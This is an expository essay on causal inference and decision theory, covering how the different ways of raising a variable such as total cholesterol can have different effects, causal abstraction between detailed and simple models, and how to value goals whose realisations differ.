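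In this notation, k stands for the means of losing weight, so two versions can differ because they produce different kinds of weight loss or because they affect the outcome other than through weight. If smoking is worse than exercise, the calculation gives the same result whether that is because smokers lose the wrong kind of weight or because they damage their lungs. So although the average can predict the results of a policy, it can't answer Pearl's question about what weight itself does.

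VanderWeele and Hernan also discuss a study by Taubman and others, which estimated how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. The study considered two ways of reaching this target, which involve quite different amounts of exercise. In the first, people who exercised less than 30 minutes would do exactly 30. In the second, each of them would do an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by similar people already above the threshold.

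The versions are harder to imagine when the variable is a state that people don't choose. In data from 229 older adults in Chicago, VanderWeele and Hernan divided people at a score of 35 on a loneliness scale running from 20 to 80. After adjustment, the lonelier group scored 2.44 points higher on a later 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 4.85. If the adjustment was sufficient, one can interpret this difference as the result of an imaginary trial that gives each person in one group a loneliness score drawn at random from those of similar people above 35, and each person in the other group a score drawn from those of similar people at 35 or below. Nobody could run this trial. VanderWeele and Hernan add that researchers who don't know what underlies a person's loneliness will find it difficult to judge whether they have adjusted for everything that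 matters.

### How much to specify

In a 2016 paper, Hernán asked whether water kills. The question is too vague to answer, and asking about a swig of fresh water is only a little better. Asking about a swig from the Broad Street pump is much better, because that pump spread cholera in London in 1854. Hernán recommends specifying the versions of a treatment "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

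This standard doesn't require every detail to be specified. The colour of the cup, for example, can be left out because it makes no difference. But people can only remove vagueness they know about. Many doctors in 1854 blamed cholera on bad air and would not have thought it mattered which pump the water came from. Similarly, researchers who have never heard of LDL and HDL would not know to specify which type of cholesterol they mean.

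Critics also object that the standard excludes important causes. Pearl complains that Hernán denies that states nobody can manipulate, such as being obese or being black, can have causal effects. Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Educational note*, count states as causes alongside events and actions, including some states that nobody can modify. VanderWeele and others answered an earlier version of the complaint by saying that interventions must be well-defined but don't have to be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to*, accepted that the theory doesn't require feasibility, but noted that nearly all the examples its teachers choose are things people can do. They also thought it unclear what an intervention is and what makes one well-defined.

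The objection is stronger against a rule that researchers must name an action than against a rule that they must say what the variable consists of. The description "thirty kilograms of body fat" doesn't include an action, and that much fat could cause death even if no doctor knew how to change it. Obesity can still count as a cause as long as researchers say which facts about the body they mean by it.

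Even this rule needs a limit. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* mentions a strong argument that no exposure studied by epidemiologists meets the consistency assumption in the strictest sense, because one can always find some variation in it. It advises being explicit about which kinds of variation an estimate covers and how their effects are likely to differ. For income, that means defining both "income" and a change in it, since the definition determines which causal pathways a study can detect. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* accordingly allows people to experience different versions of an exposure, provided the versions don't differ meaningfully in their effects.

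### Hidden versions in current research

Researchers now ask how much this matters in practice. *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the assumption of well-defined interventions in applied epidemiological research. Reviews that pool many trials face the problem too. *Are arms-based methods required to test the stable unit treatment value assumption* considers intensive-care trials of an infection-prevention treatment with several components. The trials used different versions of the treatment and got a wide range of results, so a reader can't tell which version the pooled estimate describes, even if the statistical model allows for variation between trials.

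If nobody recorded the versions of a treatment, researchers can ask how different the versions would have to be to overturn a result. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, propose a number K for this purpose. For each condition, treated and untreated, they take the risk that people have when they come to it naturally and subtract the risk they would have if somebody imposed it on them. K is this difference for the treated condition minus the same difference for the untreated one, averaged over everybody. If the way people come to a condition doesn't affect their risk, K is zero.

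Knaeble and colleagues apply it to a survey of 6,605 people, in which 34 per cent of marijuana users and 3 per cent of non-users had used hard drugs. Genes and family circumstances could explain part of the gap, but identical twins often differ in their drug use, so chance events after conception must matter too. From twin studies, they estimate that a difference of between 15 and 52 percentage points remains after allowing for anything already present at conception. The effect of marijuana then lies between .15 − K and .52 − K. If K is .15, the range is from 0 to .37, and marijuana may have no effect. They think K could plausibly be .15 or more, because people who start using marijuana on their own may also be drinking or going through misfortunes, which wouldn't accompany marijuana use that somebody imposed.

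Researchers have to choose K by judgement because they can't calculate it from the data, and a critic can choose a larger value. The method does make them state a figure where they would otherwise have assumed zero without mentioning it. Randomisation alone doesn't justify assuming zero. If people in a vaccine trial know they have had the vaccine, they may wash their hands less, and the trial then measures the combined effect of the vaccine and of knowing they have had it. Knaeble and colleagues accept a K near zero for a Covid-19 vaccine trial because neither the participants nor the investigators knew who had received the vaccine.

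The debate over social media and teenagers' mental health depends on similar differences. In many randomised trials, people who stopped using social media felt only slightly better, and critics conclude that social media can't explain much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. Felton (2026) replies in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the trials tested a different intervention. They asked people to quit for a few weeks, typically after years of use, whereas the hypothesis is about teenagers who join and stay for years. A girl who spent two years comparing herself with influencers may go on doing so through a three-week break. One trial also couldn't test both quitting and joining on the same people, because only users can quit and only non-users can join.

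Felton considers scale the most important difference. In the trials, one person quits social media while nearly all her friends stay on it. She may miss out on their plans, they may still show her posts, and their low moods may affect her own. The hypothesis, however, concerns what happened when almost everyone joined. Besides the assumption about versions, researchers in causal inference usually make a separate one, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Here that second assumption is probably false, so "less social media" can affect a teenager who gives it up alone differently from one whose whole school does.

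Felton doesn't endorse the hypothesis, and mentions economic hardship as another plausible cause of the decline. He defends it only against the objection that trials find small effects. A parent deciding whether a daughter should quit can still learn from those trials, since her friends will probably stay online. For a government considering a restriction on all teenagers, he recommends trials that assign whole groups together.

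## Fixing which micro-changes count as setting the variable

Felton advises governments to test the change they would actually make. A more general claim about what raising X does requires a rule for which changes in the parts of X count as raising it. Researchers have proposed listing the permitted changes, giving each realisation a probability, or counting only the simplest action that brings X to the stated value. Each rule is meant to give do(X = x) a single effect, but that effect can differ between rules.

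### A list of permitted changes

Rubenstein and colleagues asked when a simple causal model and a detailed one can both be right about the same system. They require a translation from states of the parts to states of the whole, such as adding LDL to HDL. They also require a translation from interventions on the parts to interventions on the whole, so that "set LDL to 110 and HDL to 70" becomes "set total cholesterol to 180". If, after translation, the two models predict the same effects for every permitted intervention, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one.

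*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes this agreement as two routes to the same place. Drawn on a square, both routes start at the bottom left with the instruction "set LDL to 110 and HDL to 70" and end at the top right with a forecast of total cholesterol and heart disease.

- Across and then up: use the detailed model to work out what happens to LDL, HDL and heart disease, and then add LDL to HDL.
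- Up and then across: translate the instruction into "set the total to 180", and then use the simple model to work out what happens to heart disease.

The simple model passes if both routes end in the same forecast for every permitted instruction. Total cholesterol fails in the linear model, where the heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Setting LDL to 110 and HDL to 70 gives a score of 150, while setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 gives 210. Both instructions translate into "set the total to 180", for which the simple model has only one forecast. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore require the routes to agree for every change in the parts compatible with the change in the whole. This is the invariance condition again, so a modeller whose variable fails it has to shorten the list of permitted instructions.

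Suppose a clinic uses only diets that leave each patient's HDL unchanged. Raising the total by 1 then always means raising LDL by 1, which adds 2 to the score, so raising the total has a single effect in this clinic. But this is the effect of raising LDL, and it doesn't apply to a clinic whose diets also change HDL.

In other cases, a short list naturally describes what people can do. Beckers and Halpern describe a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements before a vote. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The simple model keeps the two advertisements but replaces the 99 individual votes with the number of votes in each group, and the overall count with the winner. It works because the campaign can only run advertisements. If somebody could change voter 3's mind directly,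 that action would have no counterpart in the simple model, because fixing one vote doesn't determine the group's total.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages can replace individual variables if each individual variable has the same total effect on the outcomes. Suppose three shops each set an advertising budget, and the budgets affect the sales of two products. An extra pound may help one product more than the other, depending on which shop spends it, but it always adds £4 to the two products' combined sales. Raising the average budget by £1 then means spending £3 more in all, which adds £12 to combined sales and £6 to average sales per product, whichever shops spend the money. (Rubenstein and colleagues' formula omits the number of shops and would give £2. Beckers and Halpern's version corrects this.) The average budget has a definite effect because a pound adds the same amount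 to combined sales in every shop, just as HDL and LDL had equal effects in the second cholesterol example. If one shop added only £2 per pound, raising the average budget would be ambiguous, because the effect would depend on which shops spent the money.

The translation also has to respect the order in which people act. Suppose a room has two lamps, one of which stays on as long as it has a bulb, and the macro-variable is the number of lamps that are on. Taking the bulb out of the other lamp sets the number to 1, and then taking out the remaining bulb sets it to 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model but contradicts it in the simple one, because the number can't be set to both 1 and 0. Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such translations, so that someone using only the simple model can still work out what a further step would do.

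Beckers and Halpern object that almost any model passes if the list is short enough. If the list is empty and the background conditions never vary, a model of the tides is an exact transformation of a model of a bakery, and vice versa. They therefore require the agreement to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions.

Even this isn't enough. Suppose that in one house the upstairs lamp follows the hall lamp, while in another the two lamps are unconnected. If the only permitted action in the first house is to switch the hall lamp, and the only one in the second is to set both lamps alike, the two houses behave identically. A model of either house then qualifies as a transformation of the other, although the lamps are connected only in the first. The problem is that "switch the hall lamp" is translated into "set both lamps", even though the states of the lamps mean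 the same thing in both models. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving the translation of interventions from the translation of states. A change in the parts counts as setting X to x only if the states it leaves possible, once summarised, are exactly those in which X equals x.

Beckers and Halpern's example of a falling object shows what the rule excludes. The parts are the object's mass, speed and height, and the whole consists of its kinetic and potential energy. A 1-kilogram object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. Setting its mass to 2 kilograms doubles both energies if speed and height stay the same. But a 2-kilogram object can have any combination of energies, depending on its speed and height, so setting the mass to 2 doesn't count as setting the energies to anything. The simple model would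 therefore have to treat a change that doubles the energies as no intervention. Beckers and Halpern solve this by permitting only interventions that set mass, speed and height together. By the same rule, "set LDL to 110" isn't an intervention on total cholesterol unless it also states the level of HDL.

A modeller who won't shorten the list can instead measure how much the results of the two routes differ. In the first cholesterol example, researchers who see only the total predict a heart disease risk of .609 for a medium total. They are wrong by .509 if HDL is the high part and by .191 if LDL is. Méloux and colleagues report that some researchers use the worst error and others use the average. Here the worst is .509, and the average is about .28 if the two realisations are weighted by how common they are in the population.

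Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures of whether a simple explanation fits a detailed system, using ten simulated systems with known answers. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished good explanations from deliberately broken ones, and only when the interventions included the variables that the simple explanation leaves out. Such a check would detect a bypass like switching off the main breaker, which darkens the bedroom but also stops the fan.

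A list of possible changes doesn't include how likely each one is. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, point out that it may be impossible to raise the temperature of a gas by giving a single molecule an absurdly high speed and leaving the others unchanged. A modeller can remove that change from the list, but some of the remaining ones are far more probable than others, especially if the only available action is turning on an air conditioner.

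### A probability for each realisation

*Lost in Aggregation* assigns to each intervention on a total a distribution over the combinations of parts that could produce that total, called the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution (ACID). The ACID is a realisation distribution, meaning it gives the probability that do(X = x) brings about each realisation of x. On this account, every causal claim about a total presupposes such a distribution, even if nobody states it.

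Researchers usually report an effect as a single number, such as the extra earnings from a year of education. For such a number to have its usual meaning, the realisation distribution must meet three conditions:

- **Surgicality.** The intervention cuts each part off from its usual causes.
- **Aggregation rule.** Every combination of parts in the distribution adds up to the stated total.
- **Value independence.** Raising the total by one unit has the same average effect on the outcome wherever it starts.

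Surgicality excludes filling in the distribution by observing the outcomes of people whose total happens to be 180. If smokers tend to have high cholesterol, cholesterol would look harmful even if it did nothing, because smokers also have more heart disease. Observation also can't help with a total that nobody has yet. The aggregation rule excludes changes in how the parts count towards the total. For example, a manager who raises sales by selling a different range of products has changed what "sales" adds up, so earlier sales data are a poor guide to what will follow.

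Let βⱼ be the effect on the outcome of one more unit of part j, and let dⱼ be the average rise in part j for each unit added to the total. If the effects are linear, the effect of raising the total by one unit is

β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ.

For a plain sum, the d's add up to 1, so each d is one part's share of the rise. A share can be negative if one part falls while the others rise. In the cholesterol model, the formula again gives 3a − 1, where a is now LDL's average share.

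The formula depends only on the average shares. If half the patients get their extra unit entirely as LDL and the other half entirely as HDL, the average effect is 0.5, the same as if everyone's rise were half LDL and half HDL. But in the first case half the patients get worse by 2 points and half improve by 1, rather than all getting worse by 0.5.

### Two instruments, two answers

An instrument, as an earlier section explained, shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Researchers estimate the effect of the treatment by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If one unit of the instrument raises part j by δⱼ, then for a plain sum this gives

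(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (δ₁ + … + δₖ).

Each δⱼ divided by the sum of the δ's is part j's share of the rise that the instrument causes. The formula is therefore the previous one with the intervention's shares replaced by the instrument's shares, which can differ between instruments.

Suppose researchers use two genetic variants as instruments for total cholesterol. In the table, the variants have the same strengths as a pair of instruments in one of the simulations in *Lost in Aggregation*, and the effects of LDL and HDL come from the cholesterol model.

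| | Rise in LDL | Rise in HDL | Rise in total | Rise in score | Estimated effect of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| Variant B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who use variant A conclude that cholesterol harms the heart, while those who use variant B conclude that it has no effect. Neither variant affects the heart except through LDL and HDL, and larger samples would only make both teams more confident in their conclusions.

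Suppose a doctor wants to predict a diet's effect. If the diet raises the total entirely through LDL, each unit of increase adds 2 to the score, 1.125 more than the estimate from variant A. In this model, the error is three times the difference between the diet's LDL share and the instrument's. An estimate is correct for a policy if the policy raises the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did, which *Lost in Aggregation* calls an instrument-tuned intervention. Without detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects the parts, such a match is very unlikely.

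The error can also give the estimated effect the wrong sign. In another of the paper's simulations, an instrument raises two parts equally, and the policy raises the first part by 2 while lowering the second by 1. If the first part has an effect of −1 and the second an effect of 2, the estimate from the instrument is 0.5, but the policy's true effect is −4.

If all the parts have equal effects, any instrument gives the right answer, but this is a strong assumption. Economists have used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for education, because school-leaving laws keep some pupils at school slightly longer than others. Interpreting the result as the effect of education in general means assuming that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school.

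Researchers with two instruments can use the Sargan test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the instruments' estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 observations in each dataset, the test worked as expected when both instruments were strong. When either was weak, as variant B is, it rarely detected the problem at the usual strict thresholds. Agreement between the estimates doesn't rule out the problem. Two variants that raise LDL and HDL in the ratio 5 to 3 will both give 0.875, just as opening a window and running a fan that draws in outside air gave the same result for the pupils' alertness.

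In linear models with normally distributed variation, researchers who have data only on the total can't tell whether the parts of a treatment have different effects or the instrument affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the treatment. Someone who sees the parts can distinguish these cases by comparing their values, but the economists see only years of education. Existing corrections for a bypass don't solve the problem, because the right correction depends on the realisation distribution, which the data don't contain.

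### Realisations that depend on the circumstances

Rischel and Weichwald also use probabilities, but to judge a simple model rather than to define an effect. They require the modeller to state an intervention kernel, which gives a probability distribution over interventions on the parts for each value of the macro-variable. The modeller then draws an intervention from the kernel, computes its results in the detailed model, summarises them and compares the summary with the simple model's forecast. The error is roughly how well a judge could tell from one result which of the two models produced it.

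This lets the error reflect how consistently people change the variable in practice. If doctors change total cholesterol only with a few diets that affect LDL and HDL in similar ways, the kernel contains only those diets, and the error is smaller than if any diet were allowed.

Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when the realisations have very different effects. In the first cholesterol example, a kernel that gives the two medium realisations equal probability leads to a heart disease risk of .45, while untreated people with a medium total have a risk of .609. The simple model has one risk for everyone with a medium total, so it can't fit both. If the kernel instead produces the realisations in the proportions already found in the population, both risks are .609 and the error for that value vanishes, even though the two realisations still carry risks of .1 and .8. A small error therefore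 means that the model predicts well on average under that kernel, but how somebody sets the total can still matter.

Their measure is also useful when people summarise in stages, for instance by first combining LDL particles of different sizes into LDL cholesterol and then adding HDL. The error of the final summary is never more than the sum of the errors at each stage. The more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't guarantee this. In Rischel and Weichwald's example of two air conditioners, it gives errors of 0.22 for ignoring one and 0.39 for then ignoring the other, but 1.52 for ignoring both.

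*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* lets the probabilities depend on the circumstances of each case. In its insurance example, claims succeed with probability .9 under the good cheap plan and .1 under the bad one, and each company favours a different one by four to one. The paper interprets "set the plan to cheap" as drawing one of the two cheap plans with the probabilities that already hold at the customer's company. At the first company, the chance that a claim succeeds is

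.8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74,

and at the second it is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26. The paper's name for a simple model built in this way is a projected abstraction, because it moves the lost detail into the background factors that the model leaves unexplained.

In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the customer's plan. Once the exact plan is fixed, the company makes no difference, so the graph needs no arrow from company to claim. If the plan is fixed only as "cheap", the company still influences which cheap plan the customer has, so the chance of success is .74 at one company and .26 at the other. The simple model therefore needs an arrow from company to claim. Without it, the graph would imply that setting the plan to "cheap" has the same result at both companies.

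The new arrow appears because the word "cheap" leaves out something that the company affects, even though the companies handle claims the same way for identical plans. The same thing happened with the instruments, where a variant seemed to affect the heart directly because total cholesterol doesn't specify the mix of LDL and HDL.

To find the chance of success if everyone bought a cheap plan, one averages the two companies' figures according to their numbers of customers. The paper gives each company half the customers but then calculates the answer with weights of .7 and .3, which gives .596. With equal weights it is

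.5 × .74 + .5 × .26 = .5.

The expensive plan's claims succeed with probability .9, so by this calculation an expensive plan raises the chance of success by .4 compared with a cheap one.

Surgicality would give a different answer for individual customers, because the choice between the cheap plans could no longer depend on the company. If each cheap plan were equally likely, the chance of success would be .5 at both companies, which leaves the average the same but lowers the first company's figure from .74. Which figure a customer of that company should use depends on how her plan is chosen. It is .74 if a new law makes everyone buy a cheap plan and people take what their company usually sells, and .5 if a broker tosses a coin to pick the plan. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* acknowledges that there are many ways to fill in the probabilities, and the choice is a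 claim about how people will carry out the change.

### The simplest action

A sedentary man wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect his heart. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine paying similar people to smoke a pack and measuring their hearts before and after. If the participants also took up hard exercise to make up for the cigarettes, the results wouldn't answer his question. The experimenters can't keep everything else fixed, because smokers take breaks and carry lighters, and they wouldn't want to, because that would include the heart. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that smoking and exercising together doesn't count as setting the variable because it isn't the simplest change to the participants' routine that includes smoking.

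Their proposal makes this precise by giving every action a complexity score. Of the actions that bring X to the value x, only those with the lowest score count as do(X = x).

They test the idea on a small game. A player stands in one of six positions, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions win a point and even positions lose one. A player who picks at random among the positions on one side wins with probability 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right. A simple model that records only the side and the result would therefore assign going left a 2/3 probability of winning.

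Someone who goes left by always standing in position 1 wins every time, which contradicts the model. Whether that matters depends on the complexity score:

- If a more specific action is more complex, the simplest way to go left is to choose any of the three left-hand positions at random. The player then wins two times in three, and the model is correct.
- If complexity is the number of steps, the simplest way to go left is to stand in position 2, which is two steps away while the other two are three steps away. The player then loses every time, and the model is wrong.

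The advice also changes. The way to go right that takes the fewest steps is to stand in position 5, which always wins. So a player who chooses at random should go left, and one who walks as little as possible should go right. Neither score is the correct one, and Jørgensen and colleagues warn that the score must come from outside the causal model, because otherwise the test would be circular.

For many everyday instructions, people roughly agree on which action is simplest. "Darken the bedroom" means using the light switch, not the main breaker. But the easiest action can be a bad one. For some of the obese employees in the earlier example, taking up smoking may have been easier than exercising, and under a rule that counted only effort, "lose weight" would then mean taking up smoking.

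Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that common sense covers newer subjects at all. Developers can try to make a language model more honest by rewarding answers that people prefer, or by training it to follow a written set of principles. There is no shared convention for deciding whether these are two ways of carrying out the same intervention.

### Counting only the successes

A rule for what counts as setting X can also make a causal claim impossible to refute. Jørgensen and colleagues open with an invented conversation between Omar, who has measured two quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A won't change. Omar does something that brings B to 5, but A moves to 1. Sofia replies that he has intervened on A as well. He tries something else that brings B to 5 and leaves A as it was, and Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

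Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as setting B only if it leaves A unchanged, and then predicts that A will not change. She could make the same prediction even if B caused A, since she would count only actions that happened to leave A unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule of this kind, every model that fits the data from untreated people also passes every experiment.

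One might hope to avoid this by adopting reasonable principles about what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
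- An action that creates a connection between variables which the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Together these principles lead back to Sofia's position that an action counts as setting a variable only when the model's prediction comes true. Suppose an action counts as setting X to x, but its results differ from the model's prediction. The fourth principle ensures that the results fit the model's graph, so the model can reproduce them with some other intervention, perhaps one that changes several variables at once. By the third principle, adding that intervention to the list doesn't affect whether the action counts as setting X to x. By the first principle, the action also counts as the other intervention, because its results match. The action now counts as two interventions with different predicted results, which the second principle forbids. So it can't have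 counted as setting X to x.

A model can fail only if we give up at least one of the principles. For example, we can give up the second and count any action that gives X the stated value as setting X, whatever else it changes. Raising LDL alone then counts as raising total cholesterol, and it refutes a model that predicts a rise of 0.5 in the score. But when many actions are available, some of them will refute almost any useful summary. Counting only the simplest actions refutes fewer models but can still refute some, as in the game when complexity is the number of steps.

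The same reasoning can protect a belief that raising X helps people. Suppose a charity believes that raising families' incomes improves their children's health. In one town it arranges overtime for the parents, and the children's health gets worse. The charity says that this wasn't really raising incomes, because it took the parents away from home. In a second town it gives the families cash, they spend it on a car, and the children's health doesn't change. The charity says that this was really buying a car. In a third town the families spend the cash on better food, the children's health improves, and the charity concludes that higher incomes make children healthier. It can keep this belief whatever happens, because it reclassifies each failure as something other than raising incomes.

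Any of these excuses may be right. Overtime does affect children in ways other than through income, and extra money affects a child partly through what the family buys. The excuses become a problem when the charity decides what counts only after seeing the children's health. If overtime doesn't count as raising incomes, the charity has to exclude it in the towns where health improved as well as in those where health got worse. If only money spent on food counts, the charity's finding is about spending on food.

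After torcetrapib raised HDL but increased deaths, researchers who had hoped to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL could say that the trial had not tested raising HDL, because the drug also raised blood pressure and aldosterone. This was a fair objection, since they could measure both changes without knowing who had died. It also implied that a similar drug without these side effects would prevent heart attacks, which could be tested. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, two later drugs that raised HDL by the same mechanism, did not reduce cardiovascular events. Somebody determined to save the idea could still have replied that these drugs raised the wrong kind of HDL, but that would have been just an excuse unless they said which kind was right before the next trial.

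## How good is "increase X" when its realisations differ in value

Torcetrapib raised patients' HDL by 72 per cent, but nobody considered this a success. The researchers had wanted higher HDL only because they expected it to prevent heart attacks. Other people with the goal "increase X" want more X for its own sake, or use "more X" as shorthand for something narrower. When some ways of increasing X are better than others, we need to know which of these a person means before we can judge how good their goal is.

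### Three meanings of the same goal

A walker may want to cover 1,000 miles this year simply because she likes the idea. If so, every way of reaching the total is worth the same to her, whether she takes a few very long walks or many short ones.

Most people who want lower cholesterol want it for the sake of something else, such as a healthy heart. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, gives the example of wanting a hammer to hang up a picture. Someone who stops believing the hammer will help may stop wanting it, while wanting the picture up as much as ever. Similarly, someone might want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and want it again on hearing that the beer is free, without any change in what they basically care about. A patient who learns about HDL may likewise stop wanting a lower total while still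 wanting a healthy heart.

The wording of a goal may also leave out part of what its author wants. Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, describes Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. Fara holds that "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is still true, so a true report of a desire can leave out part of its content. This is a problem for theories that treat reports of desires like reports of beliefs and so require the words after "wants" to give the exact content of the desire.

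Not everyone shares Fara's intuition about the minnow. Some philosophers say that Fiona's desire is satisfied even though Fiona herself is not. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, therefore argue from what people are inclined to do. They assume that people tend to do whatever they believe would satisfy their desires. Millie, eating a biscuit, says that she wants some milk. The only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she isn't inclined to drink it, though nothing is stopping her. If any milk at all would satisfy her desire, she would be inclined to drink it.

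One could reply that Millie is inclined to drink the spoiled milk but wants even more not to be ill, just as someone may want a Porsche but not buy it for fear of bankruptcy. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the case of Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. Trina wants a tree planted by tonight to block the view, but the only trees available are bonsais. If somebody offered to plant one for free, she wouldn't mind either way. She has no competing desire holding her back, so she is indifferent because a bonsai wouldn't give her anything she wanted.

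A gardener told to "plant a tree by tonight, and don't do any harm" could plant the bonsai and comply fully, so a ban on harm doesn't make up for an incomplete description. Philosophers dispute whether Millie's words, "I want milk", are strictly true, but that matters less to somebody who has to act on them. Whether the words are true but incomplete or false but helpful, the listener has to work out that sour milk won't do.

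Suppose HDL protects the heart, as in the stylised example, and a patient lowers her total cholesterol by losing HDL. If she wanted the lower number for itself, nothing has gone wrong. If she wanted it to protect her heart, she got what she asked for, but it harmed her. If "lower my cholesterol" was short for "lower my LDL", she didn't get what she asked for. The researchers in Spirtes and Scheines's example can't have meant LDL, because they had never heard of it, but they could have meant "lower cholesterol in a way that protects the heart".

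### When the value of X is all that matters

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person wants more. Suppose a patient prefers LDL at 110 with HDL at 70 to LDL at 130 with HDL at 50. Both add up to 180, so any utility function of the total alone gives them the same number, as if she were indifferent between them. A utility function of X alone can therefore represent someone's preferences only if, for every value of X, they are indifferent among all its realisations.

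The lecture notes call this property uniform utility, meaning that a person doesn't care how a proposition comes true. Their example is somebody who cares about exactly two things, being free from pain and being admired. The utilities are:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

Each of the four combinations settles everything this person cares about. "In pain" does not, because it could be worth 1 or −5. If q is the probability of being admired when in pain, being in pain is worth

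1 × q − 5 × (1 − q) = 6q − 5.

That is −2 if q is a half and 1 if admiration is certain. The figures in the table depend only on what the person wants, but the value of "in pain" also depends on what the person believes.

Ordinary choices can fail the condition too. Emily has no preference between a red mug and a blue one, and buys the red. She then refuses an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. No function of only her final mug and money fits both her indifference and her refusal, because if the mugs are equally good, the blue one with £1 is better. Her behaviour makes sense once the outcome includes whether she gave up something she owned.

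The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice avoids the problem by requiring descriptions of outcomes that are specific in every way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of lemonade, which is better on hot days than on cold ones. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse a description. Adding "in hot weather" may make it fine enough, unless it also matters whom one drinks it with. But someone who is free to add any detail after seeing a person's choices can make almost any behaviour look consistent, much as the charity could protect its belief about incomes by reclassifying each failure. Some philosophers therefore limit which differences a person may reasonably care about.

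Indifference among realisations doesn't require them to have the same effects. In the second cholesterol example, the HDL pill and the LDL pill lead to the same risk of heart disease but to different risks of Disease 1 and Disease 2. Let d₁ and d₂ be how bad those two diseases are for a patient, and suppose that their badness simply adds up. She is indifferent between the HDL pill, on the left, and the LDL pill, on the right, if

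.9d₁ + .3d₂ = .2d₁ + .8d₂,

which means that Disease 2 is 1.4 times as bad as Disease 1. For this patient, "a medium total" has a single value although the pills do quite different things to her. Another patient who considers the diseases equally bad should prefer the LDL pill.

### Weighing the realisations by their probabilities

If the realisations of a goal differ in value, one can average them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the standard rule in the 1960s. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

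U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B),

where U is utility and P(A | A or B) is the probability of A on the supposition that one of the two is true.

The lecture notes explain the rule with a picnic that could take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Someone who likes Alder and Buckeye equally shouldn't be twice as pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" as to hear "Alder", so the utilities can't simply be added. If she prefers Alder, the utility of "Alder or Buckeye" should fall between those of the two parks, and close to Alder's if she thinks Buckeye very unlikely. The probabilities have to be conditional on the picnic being in Alder or Buckeye. It will almost certainly be in Cedar Park, so unconditional probabilities would give the other two almost no weight.

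A coarse option is therefore never better than its best realisation or worse than its worst. A person can also want one realisation without wanting the coarse option that includes it. For example, someone who would love a picnic in Alder but hate one in Buckeye may dread hearing that it will be in one of the two.

An earlier section averaged the two heart-disease risks in the first cholesterol example in this way. If p is the probability of the harmful realisation, setting the total to medium gives a risk of .1 + .7p, which is below the population's .484 if p is under about .55. For a patient known to have a high total, whose risk is .3, p has to be below about .29, and for one known to have a low total, whose risk is .4, it has to be below about .43. If p is .4 for a particular pill, the instruction to set the total to medium is good advice for the average person and for the patient with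 a low total, but bad advice for the patient with a high one.

The average also shows how much it is worth to find out which realisation to expect. With p at .5, somebody who acts blindly lowers the risk from .484 to .45. If she could first learn what the pill does, she would use it only if it raised HDL, and the expected risk would be

.5 × .1 + .5 × .484 = .292.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision.

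Jeffrey's rule takes p as given, and the obvious source for p can be the wrong one. If we learn that a stranger's total cholesterol is medium, we should set p to .73, the share of people with medium totals whose LDL is high. But a doctor who used that figure for her own patients would refuse to bring anyone's total to medium, even if her only pill worked by raising HDL.

### Who chooses the realisation

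An intervention in Pearl's causal models sets a variable to a constant, so it cannot represent an action such as "set X to x₂ or x₃", which leaves the value open. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, asks whether imaging, a method from philosophy, could handle such actions. Imaging assigns a probability to each possible world. To suppose that a statement is true, one moves the probability of each world where it is false to the most similar worlds where it is true.

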